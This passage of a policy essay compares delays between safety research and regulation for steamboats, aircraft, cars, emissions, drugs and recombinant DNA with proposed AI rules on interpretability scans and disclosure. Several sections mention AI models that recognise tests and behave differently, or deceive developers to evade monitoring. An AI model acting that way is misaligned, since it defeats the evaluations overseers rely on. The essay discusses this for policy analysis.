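Explosions were becoming rarer long before either law. Builders improved boilers by trial and error, and by about 1850 many boats had a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was stopped, which is when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the 1838 law after accounting for this trend and for crowding on the boats. The explosion rate roughly halved after the law, but it had fallen almost as much in the previous period without any federal law.

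The researchers did find a large effect of the 1852 law. They also projected the rate of explosions if the earlier pattern had continued. Multiplying the projected rates by each year's traffic gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with 47 that happened, a reduction of 64%. The reduction shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860 because the projected rate kept falling. Other changes around 1852 may explain part of the reduction, but the effect was weaker when the researchers assumed a later starting date and not significant when they assumed an earlier one.

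The benefit was not obvious to people at the time. In 1853 the western rivers had only five explosions, with ten deaths, the lowest death rate in the series. But Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained soon after the law took effect that a great number of accidents had still taken place. Its complaint was about steamboat accidents in general, including fires and collisions.

Langlois and colleagues correct Burke's claim that the industry was out of control, but they support his claim that a well-designed law saved many lives. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their evidence for this is weaker. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its 1836 report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. The government distributed 10,000 copies of a later report that quoted it at length, but only around 1849, after most of the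 early improvement.

The 1852 law did not solve the problem for good. In April 1865 the Sultana, carrying more than six times its permitted number of passengers, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people, many of them Union soldiers on their way home. The law also did not cover boilers on land. In March 1881 Scientific American published a count of boiler explosions that had killed 259 people and injured 555. Of these explosions, 47 happened at woodworking mills and 15 on boats and docks.

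Rules for these boilers came much later. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules within about three years, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a model code that other states could adopt, according to the trade magazine Design World. That was 78 years after Bache's report. Boilers burst for the same physical reasons in factories and on rivers, so a lack of knowledge about those reasons cannot explain most of the difference in timing.

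### Early aviation

In March 1915 Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) to direct research on "the problems of flight". It started with $5,000 a year and twelve unpaid members. NACA opened its own laboratory in Virginia in 1920, and two years later it had a wind tunnel that could test small models under realistic conditions.

Air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized aircraft. The comparison depends mainly on the Reynolds number,

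Re = ρvL / μ

where ρ is the density of the air, v its speed, L the size of the object and μ the air's viscosity. A model one twentieth of the real size has one twentieth of the Reynolds number at the same speed. The NACA tunnel compressed the air to about twenty times its normal density, which made up the difference. Designers got much better estimates of lift and drag, but the main purpose was to build better aircraft, and safety was only one of the benefits.

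Until 1926, almost anyone in the United States could build an aircraft and sell rides in it without federal approval. Nobody kept a complete count of flying deaths, but the Post Office's air mail service alone lost more than thirty pilots between 1918 and 1927, many of them in bad weather.

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The first regulations took effect at the end of that year. Manufacturers had to submit drawings and calculations showing that an aircraft was strong enough, and in March 1927 the department approved its first design, a small biplane called the Buhl Airster.

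The central requirement was a load factor, which is how many times its own weight an aircraft's structure has to support. The factor is 1 in level flight and 2 in a steady turn banked at 60 degrees. Pulling out of a dive can raise it much higher. In the early 1920s NACA's staff measured these forces in flight, and the committee published tests in which the army pilot James Doolittle reached nearly eight times the force of gravity.

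These measurements were relevant to the new requirements, which were probably based more on army and navy practice. Since the First World War, military engineers had been turning wings upside down and piling sandbags on them to see when they broke. As with the boiler test, regulators relied on a simple method that already existed. NACA had more influence on the decision to regulate than on the content of the requirements, because it had been asking for a federal aviation law since the early 1920s.

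Its research shaped the rules more clearly after they were in force. Designers knew roughly what forces a pilot could cause, but not what forces a storm could. In the 1930s NACA put recorders on aircraft in ordinary service, and its engineers worked out the load from a sudden upward gust:

Δn = ρaVU / 2w

Here Δn is the increase in the load factor, V is the aircraft's speed, U is the speed of the gust, w is the weight per unit of wing area, and a is the rate at which lift increases with the angle of the wing. For an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second, with a = 4.5 and w = 600 newtons per square metre, a gust of 9 metres a second adds about 2.5, so the wing has to hold about 3.5 times the aircraft's weight. American regulators adopted a gust requirement of this kind in the 1930s, several years after the first certificates.

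In 1931, a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people on board, including the famous football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators came to suspect that moisture had weakened the glue inside the wooden wing. The crash exposed a gap in the early system, because inspectors could not see such damage without removing part of the wing's plywood skin. The department temporarily grounded the type and then required internal inspections, which made these aircraft expensive to keep.

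Airline travel became much safer during the 1930s, but it is hard to say how much of this came from certification, because metal aircraft, better engines, radio navigation and weather reports all arrived in the same period. No estimate of the 1926 Act's effect is as good as the one for the 1852 steamboat law.

### Car crashes

Most early work on road safety tried to prevent crashes by improving drivers and roads. Hugh DeHaven instead asked why some people survived crashes that killed others. He had survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in 1917 and believed that his seat belt buckle had caused some of his worst injuries.

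In 1942 DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. The important quantity was their stopping distance. If someone falls from height h and stops over a distance d, the average deceleration is roughly h/d times gravity. For a fall of 30 metres that ends in 15 centimetres of soft earth, that is about 200 times gravity. DeHaven concluded that people could survive forces of this size for a very short time if the body was well supported.

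The same reasoning applies to a car. Suppose one hits a wall at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, and its front crumples by 60 centimetres. A tightly belted driver stops with the car:

v² / 2d = 13.9² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 161 m/s²

which is about 16 times gravity. An unbelted driver keeps moving until they hit the steering wheel or dashboard, and may then stop in 5 centimetres, at nearly 200 times gravity. The force is also concentrated on the head or chest.

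John Stapp, an air force doctor, tested how much deceleration a strapped-in person could bear, often using himself as the subject. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled to 632 miles an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds. The deceleration averaged about 21 times gravity and peaked at more than 40. He was temporarily blinded but recovered. Few car crashes would subject a belted driver to that much deceleration for that long.

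Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University, where DeHaven worked, collected police and medical reports on real accidents. They found that people thrown out of a car were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, contrary to the common belief that it was safer to be thrown clear. The armed forces and the Public Health Service paid for much of the work, and Ford and Chrysler later contributed. Manufacturers responded with stronger door latches, and Ford offered optional seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956.

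By the mid-1950s, researchers knew enough to justify belts, better latches and softer interiors, but Congress made no general rule for another decade. In 1964 it told the agency that buys the government's cars to set safety standards for them. In September 1966 it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covered all new cars.

The Act told regulators to base their first standards on existing ones, and they borrowed heavily from the government's requirements for the cars it bought. They issued twenty standards in January 1967, and most took effect a year later. New cars had to have lap belts, shoulder belts for the outer front seats, stronger doors and steering columns that collapsed in a crash.

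### What belts achieved

Comparing the death rates of people with and without belts can mislead, because careful drivers are more likely to wear one. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, published a better method in 1986, which compares two people in the same car. Suppose that when neither front-seat occupant wears a belt, 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers. When only the driver wears one, 55 drivers die for every 100 passengers. The belt's effect is then

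1 − (55/100) / (100/100) = 45%

The counts are invented, but the result matches the estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, that lap and shoulder belts reduce a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. The agency also estimates that belts saved roughly 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of the lives saved by all the vehicle safety technologies it studied.

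This method measures what happens once a crash has begun, so it would miss any tendency of drivers to take more risks because they feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that such risk-taking had cancelled out the benefit of the standards. Most later research found that this risk-taking had a much smaller effect.

According to figures from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, reproduced by Langlois and colleagues, national deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, from 6.0 to 5.5, and then by 39% in the next ten years, to 3.35. Better roads and the lower speed limits that followed the 1973 oil crisis account for some of the later drop, but the figures suggest that the standards also had some effect.

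Research in the 1950s had shown that seat belts worked, but not how to persuade people to wear them. Even with belts fitted in cars, only about one American in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use rose after New York became the first state to require it, in 1984, and is now around 90%.

### The cost of the delay

The length of each delay depends on when one thinks people knew enough. The table starts each delay at a fairly late date, when researchers had published results or engineers had a working test that lawmakers could have used.

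| Case | Usable knowledge | Effective rule | Gap | Deaths in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1836 | 1852 | 16 years | About 1,970 in explosions on western rivers |
| Aircraft | About 1918 | 1926 | 8 years | No complete count |
| Cars | About 1955 | 1967 | 12 years | About 500,000 on all American roads |

The first gap would lengthen to 35 years if counted from the British committee of 1817, and the third to 25 years if counted from DeHaven's study of falls.

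A rule would have prevented only some of these deaths. If a law like the 1852 one had immediately followed Bache's report, and had cut deaths by 64%, as the 1852 law cut explosions, it would have saved about 1,260 people. This estimate may be too high, because there were few trained inspectors in 1836.

Suppose half of the 500,000 people who died were in the front seats of cars. If every car had had belts and everyone had worn them, a 45% reduction in deaths would have saved about 112,000 people. If only 15% had worn them, belts would have saved about 17,000. A rule for new cars would also have taken years to reach most cars on the road. The collapsing steering columns and stronger doors would have saved more people, because they work without any effort from the driver.

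The loss was probably much smaller for aircraft, since few people flew before 1926. Bad weather and engine trouble also caused many early crashes, which a rule about wing strength would not have prevented.

### What made Congress act

Congress seldom acted because the science had improved. The explosion of the Moselle did more to bring about the 1838 law than the Institute's report, which had been available to House members for two years. The 1852 law followed a series of disasters, but it also had support from people who expected to benefit. Associations of skilled engineers wanted licences that would drive out cheaper, badly trained rivals, and western boat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections.

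Aviation companies asked for regulation because they thought passengers, insurers and investors would stay away from an industry in which anyone could fly any aircraft. In September 1925, the navy airship Shenandoah crashed, killing 14 people. The crash and a public quarrel over military aviation led President Coolidge to appoint a board of inquiry. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act the following spring.

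A book and a scandal gave car safety regulation its decisive push. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of neglecting safety and drew on the crash research to show that better designs were possible. General Motors had private detectives investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. The car safety bill first passed the Senate and the House that summer with no recorded votes against it.

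Science still mattered. Bernhardt argues that disagreement about the causes of explosions slowed steamboat legislation, and the House had little information to work from in 1824. Nader's accusation would have been weaker without evidence that people could survive crashes in better cars. Research gave Congress something useful to enact when it was ready to act, but Congress could also ignore research, as it did in 1838.

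Knowledge did not always lead to a rule. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how Britain held many inquiries into boiler explosions on land but never set up regular state inspection in this period. So even a government that sincerely promises to regulate AI once the science matures may wait for a disaster instead.

A committee of the U.S. Congress recorded the main argument against steamboat laws, which was that owners and crews didn't need a law to make them careful because owners lose money when a boat explodes and crews risk their lives. The committee replied that owners were usually groups of people who ran their business through agents. The argument was partly right, since boats were becoming safer without effective regulation, but the 1852 law improved safety well beyond that trend.

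### How AI differs

In all three cases, regulators could start with a crude test that measured something directly relevant, such as whether a boiler leaked under pressure or a wing broke under the weight of sandbags. Interpretability has no equivalent test for deception. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues describes a broader problem, "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Some AI models can also tell that they are being tested, and could behave differently as a result.

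AI also changes much faster than steamboat engines did. The basic western steamboat engine had taken its final form by the end of the 1830s, so a test designed in 1836 was still useful in 1852. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a sixteen-year gap between research and regulation would cover dozens of generations, and many of the methods would be obsolete by the end. For AI, funding the research and drafting the rules would have to overlap, as they did in aviation during the 1930s.

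AI also differs from these cases in who has the evidence. Steamboats exploded in public, often beside a town, and newspapers listed the dead. Cornell's researchers got their accident reports from the police and doctors, so they did not need a manufacturer's permission. With AI, the developer usually has the model's weights, its activations and the records of what it did. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release, which would give outsiders some of the kind of evidence Cornell got from police reports.

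Boilers and cars also failed one at a time, so researchers could compare hundreds of accidents before deciding what to change. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so an input that triggers a flaw could cause failures in many places on the same day. If the first serious failure is very large, researchers will have no series of smaller accidents to learn from.

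AI failures should be easier to study than explosions in one respect. Bache complained that the people who knew most about an explosion had often died in it, and that survivors gave unreliable accounts. A developer that has kept the model and a full record of its inputs can rerun it and examine its activations at each step. Outside researchers can do the same only if the developer has to keep those records and give them access.

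## Cases where rules came first, or research was a reason for delay

Lawmakers acted late on steamboats, aircraft and cars, using knowledge they already had. They have sometimes done the opposite and set a standard that no technology available at the time could meet, which economists call technology-forcing. The best-known example is the American limits on car exhaust from 1970, which followed an attempt to let the technology come before the rules.

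### California waits for a device

In the early 1960s, California promised to require exhaust controls on new cars once it had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. It wanted two so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. Miller and Solomon (2009) call this policy "technology-following" in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*.

The policy gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, because they did not have to fit controls until the state had certified two devices. In March 1964 they told the state that they could not fit controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, all from independent firms. Three were catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into harmless gases. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. They used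 none of the four certified devices, and many independent developers left the field.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled that October, so no court ruled on the allegation.

The episode shows the risk of having a law take effect only once the science is ready. An earlier section suggested requiring a scan of AI models once two independent teams had measured the scan's false-alarm rate at below 1%. That trigger has the same form as California's, and a developer could delay it by refusing the teams access to its models. The law would have to guarantee access or set a date on which some duty begins even if the trigger hasn't been met.

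### The 90% rule

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. This lowered the limit for carbon monoxide from 34 to 3.4 grams per mile and the limit for hydrocarbons from 4.1 to 0.41. A limit of 0.4 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides would follow in 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, said that protecting health might mean asking industry "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

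Congress set the limits and left carmakers free to develop or license any device that met them, according to Johnson (2016), *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*. The law also allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology still wasn't available. Meanwhile, the National Academy of Sciences would study whether the limits were feasible.

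Five companies asked for a suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, partly by subpoena. Only one car met both limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to meet them. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, therefore had to rely on a forecast. His staff took each car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for wear, with further corrections for leaded fuel and mass production. A car that emitted 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass with a wear factor of 1.5, at 0.375 grams, but fail with a factor of 1.7, at 0.425. The National Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits under certain conditions. Ruckelshaus refused the suspension in May.

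One of his officials, George Allen, had explained why refusing to suspend the limits might be the safer mistake. If the agency suspended them and the technology then arrived, it could hardly reinstate them, because companies would have relied on the suspension. If it refused and the technology did not arrive, it could relax the limits later. The same reasoning favours a repealable rule in the worked example about scanning AI models.

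The companies sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals sent the decision back in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The opinion identifies a problem with Allen's argument. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in developing converters. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute because General Motors couldn't meet them, Ford would be stuck with more expensive cars that drove worse. The worked example left out this disadvantage. A late repeal hurts the company that took the rule seriously, so companies that expect one have a reason to put less effort into complying.

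The court also doubted that the government would use the EPA's power to stop the big carmakers from selling their 1975 models, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. A year's delay would do little environmental harm, since earlier limits had already cut hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 80%.

By April 1973 the technology looked much better. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) records that six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two came close. Ruckelshaus now thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried mainly about production, since the industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year and had never mass-produced them. A General Motors vice president had warned that fitting them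 to every 1975 car might stop production entirely, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

Ruckelshaus suspended the limits for a year and set weaker ones, which still allowed only half the emissions permitted for 1974 cars. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set stricter limits, which he judged would require a converter on every new passenger car. Companies would then learn to make converters on a scale small enough that a mistake would not shut down the industry. Ford and General Motors had proposed limits that would require converters on all their California models. An AI regulator could similarly apply a new test to a small group of models first.

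### How close the technology was

In 1975 General Motors fitted catalytic converters to all its cars, Chrysler to 75% and Ford to 70%, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979). Lead ruins the catalyst, so unleaded petrol also went on sale, and lead levels in the air fell sharply.

After further postponements, the full limit for hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the other two in 1981, by which time Congress had relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram, according to *Milestones*, an EPA timeline. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* criticizes the unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up in court. That criticism is fair for the 1970s, but the limits kept tightening afterwards. By 2004 the nitrogen oxide limit was 0.07 grams, about 98% below the 1975 level. Cars today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How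 California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The companies probably would not have done this without a law. They had passed over catalytic devices in 1964, and few drivers would pay extra for clean air that everyone else would breathe too. But the technology Congress was asking for was already partly developed. The industry's own researchers had called catalysts the most promising approach in 1957. The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the end of that decade, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the remaining problems were durability, leaded fuel and mass production.

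Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. A three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants at once, works only if the engine keeps its mixture of air and fuel very close to 14.5 to 1, and that requires an oxygen sensor and electronic control. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California published tests of Volvos that emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half of the original limit, and used less fuel than Volvo's more polluting models. Dexter credits catalyst makers with the core technology and two Swedish carmakers, Volvo and Saab, with bringing it to market. Both carmakers were losing American sales because of rising costs and hoped to win them back with better technology. So the strictest limit did force the development of new technology, but mostly by firms that had less to lose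 than Detroit's carmakers.

California tried the same approach in 1990 with a technology that was much further from ready. It required carmakers to sell a growing share of zero-emission cars, which in practice meant electric ones. Batteries were not good enough, and the state weakened the rule several times. Miller and Solomon argue that the rule still sped up work on batteries and helped hybrid cars reach the market.

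A technology-forcing rule therefore seems most likely to work if the scientific principle is known and anyone can measure the result. Interpretability meets neither condition. Nobody has shown that a scan can reliably find deception in a model trained to hide it, and deception has no unit of measurement comparable to grams of pollutant per mile. Even a good measure can fail if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen wrote software that switched its diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only under test conditions, and examiners fear that AI models could similarly change their behaviour when tested.

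The escape clause is easier to apply to AI. A carmaker that wanted more time had to explain at a public hearing what it had tried, and the EPA could demand data from its suppliers and rivals. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel examines how these hearings produced knowledge for regulators, companies and consumer advocates. An AI law could impose a duty and let developers apply for a delay on the same terms.

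### Proof that medicines work

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more data on the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects in other countries. This safety disaster led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from "adequate and well controlled" studies, according to Global Health NOW.

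A control group is important because many patients recover without treatment. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a sore joint get better within a month. A doctor who gives 100 of them a useless pill will see about 60 recover and may well credit the pill. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to take either the pill or a dummy. About 60% of each group recovers, so the pill's apparent effect disappears.

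Researchers already knew how to run proper drug trials before 1962. British scientists had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis treatment, in 1948. But drug companies could sell drugs without a proper trial, and they often relied on doctors' opinions instead. The 1962 law made trials a condition of sale, and their number rose steeply until they were routine. Congress left the details open, and the FDA did not define "adequate and well controlled" until 1970.

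Congress also told the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. From 1966 to 1969, thirty National Academy of Sciences panels of six experts each assessed some 16,000 claimed uses. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. A drug that was ineffective for some claimed uses could stay on the market for the others. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 (31%) not effective, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

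The panels relied on data from the companies, and a lack of proof does not show that a drug is useless. Still, doctors had prescribed these products for years, and neither their experience nor competition had removed the ones that failed. This is a reason to doubt that the market will sort good interpretability tools from bad ones.

The law had drawbacks too. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman, in 1973, used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted about 40 a year, but companies introduced only about 16, and he blamed the law for the difference.

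The American requirement for proof of efficacy, introduced in 1962, probably gets too much blame for the fall in new drugs. The number had begun to fall before then, and it also fell in countries that did not yet require such proof. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, so a simple count overstates the loss.

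The higher cost of trials did the most harm to drugs with small markets. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, traces the idea of "orphaned" drugs to the costly trials that followed the 1962 law. Companies had little reason to test a treatment for a disease that affects a few thousand people. In 1983 Congress responded with tax credits for those trials and seven years of exclusive sales, using incentives to correct a side effect of the 1962 mandate.

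The drug law could be a model for an AI rule more modest than compulsory scanning. Developers could choose not to scan their models, but any developer that cited a scan as evidence of safety would have to publish the scan's hit and false-alarm rates from a controlled test. Researchers already know how to run such tests, using sealed models with and without planted flaws, but hardly anyone has been required to run one.

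### A pause, then conditions on grants

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives in the human gut, so the scientists feared that a modified strain might escape and spread, perhaps carrying genes that cause cancer. They had no evidence that this had happened. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

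In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this principle into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, required specially weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

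NIH did not need a new law to introduce the guidelines, and it could change them by publishing a notice. They were a condition of funding, so a researcher who broke them could lose a grant. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

Scientists then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* at a high-containment laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other work indicated that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the gut and would be very hard to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt.

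This worked quickly because the people under the restrictions could also produce the evidence. Biologists wanted to get back to work, and they could do so by showing that an experiment was safe. California's carmakers had the opposite incentive, because the duty did not apply to them until someone proved that a device worked. A provisional rule can therefore speed up research if the companies it restricts gain from finding the answer.

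The precedent has limits. Scientists largely wrote the rules for their own work and set aside questions such as biological weapons. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily, and Congress debated bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the precautions had been a waste of time. The hazard turned out to be small, so the case is not evidence that a similar pause would contain a large one.

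Grant conditions would also cover less of AI research than they did of recombinant DNA research. Universities did most of the early DNA work with public money, whereas companies build the leading AI models with private money. A government could attach similar conditions to its purchasing contracts, but a developer could decline the contract and keep developing its models.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

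By 1953, studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer. That February, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link. In January 1954, the leading tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and set up a committee to fund it.

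The committee and its successor paid for research until the late 1990s. Some of it was good science, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes cause cancer. The companies could also respond to each new study by promising more research. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, stated the purpose openly when it wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

The delay affected the law. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the first federal warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous". In the California report that Newsom requested, Bommasani and colleagues describe how the companies lobbied for this single line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The companies reached a national settlement with state governments in 1998, 44 years after the *Frank Statement*. It required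 them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years, and litigation opened their files to the public.

Oil companies had better forecasts than the public did. A graph in an internal Exxon briefing from November 1982 projected that carbon dioxide would reach about 415 parts per million by 2019 and that the world would be nearly 1°C warmer, which is close to what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by Exxon's scientists proved accurate. In 1980 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down the risk and promoted more fossil fuel production. In a plan drafted for the institute in 1998, one measure of success was that ordinary citizens would recognise uncertainties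 in climate science.

The California report calls the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive". That is too strong for 1980, when independent scientists were still unsure how much warming to expect and whether it had begun. The companies were at fault for expressing more doubt in public than their own scientists did in private. This distinction matters for AI because a developer can honestly believe that its evidence of a danger is weak. In that case, it should publish the evidence so that others can judge it.

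Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, and Anthropic's system cards report unflattering findings about its own models. But it took decades of lawsuits for outsiders to learn what the tobacco companies knew, and AI companies could still be withholding worse findings than the ones they publish. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders access to company records are the practical ways to check.

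### Signs of a sincere call for research

The wording of a call for more research reveals little about the motive, though the terms of the proposed research reveal more. Casper and colleagues quote a 1965 witness on tobacco and a 1990 critic of climate action alongside recent opponents of AI regulation, and the quotations are hard to tell apart.

| Call for research | Question | Deadline | Who paid | What would follow |
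|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Which experiments are dangerous, and what would contain them? | A meeting early in 1975 | Mostly public funders | Risky work stays on hold until scientists agree on precautions |
| National Academy study of car emissions, 1970 | Can carmakers meet the 1975 limits? | Regular reports before the limits applied | The government | The limits apply, with a delay of one year at most |
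| Tobacco companies, 1954 | "All phases of tobacco use and health" | None | The companies | Nothing specified |
| Oil industry, 1980s and 1990s | How certain is climate science? | None | Companies and governments | Nothing specified |

The research question needs to be stated so that someone can tell when it has been answered. Tobacco companies could always find another phase of tobacco use to study. A deadline stops one inconclusive study from leading to another. Nobody can promise a discovery by a given date, but the deadline can require a report on what researchers know by then, as the National Academy's deadline did.

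Independent funding makes unwelcome findings more likely to appear. Company funding doesn't make a result wrong, and refusing it in a field like interpretability would exclude much of the best work. But companies that fund research should at least have no control over which questions researchers ask or whether they publish.

The commitment to act is probably the hardest part to fake. Someone who opposes a rule because the evidence is weak should be able to describe evidence that would change their mind. It also helps to ask who loses by waiting, since those people have little reason to prolong it. Berg and his colleagues gave up their own experiments while the question was open, whereas the tobacco companies went on selling cigarettes.

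By these standards, Newsom's call for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 looks largely sincere. He asked outside experts for a report, they delivered it in June 2025, and three months later he signed a narrower law on transparency. Amodei's 2025 argument against requiring companies to scan their models meets some of the standards. He posed a fairly clear question, whether interpretability can reliably detect most problems in a model, and set a target date of 2027. But Anthropic pays for much of the research that would answer it, and he did not say that the company would support a requirement if the answer were yes. Anthropic could easily say so now and state what error rates would satisfy it.

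A sincere request for delay can still be unwise. An honest researcher may ask for more time than is safe, while a company protecting its own interests may be right that a test doesn't work. Legislators can avoid judging motives by writing the terms themselves, as Congress did in 1970 when it ordered the National Academy's study and set the limits in the same law.

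## Laws that adjust as the science improves

Lawmakers can pass a law now whose requirements change later, as methods for examining AI models improve. Such a law has to specify what triggers the change and who decides when the trigger has been met, and lawmakers can get either wrong.

### Disclosure in California and New York

The mildest design, used in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires companies to publish their safety practices and follow them. The law's full requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

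The company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover safeguards and the use of outside assessors. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

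SB 53 does not mention interpretability. A company can comply without examining a model's internals or saying whether it did. The most relevant provision requires a company to describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers came to regard scanning a model's internals as good practice, a company would have to describe its approach to that consensus, so developers would decide when the law began to cover scanning.

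Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This rule again favours a company that never looks inside its model, since it may never discover an incident to report.

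New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the basic contents of a company's report, which match California's. But New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the Act. The department might be able to require companies to describe how they examine a model's internals, while California would probably need a new law to do so.

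### What disclosure has produced so far

SB 53 lets a company use a system card as its report, so recent cards give some idea of what these reports will contain. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated how often the model's internals showed that it recognised a test. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discussed how the model reasons about grading in its written chain of thought. Both are informative, but nobody can use them to tell which model is more likely to deceive people, because the companies chose to measure different things.

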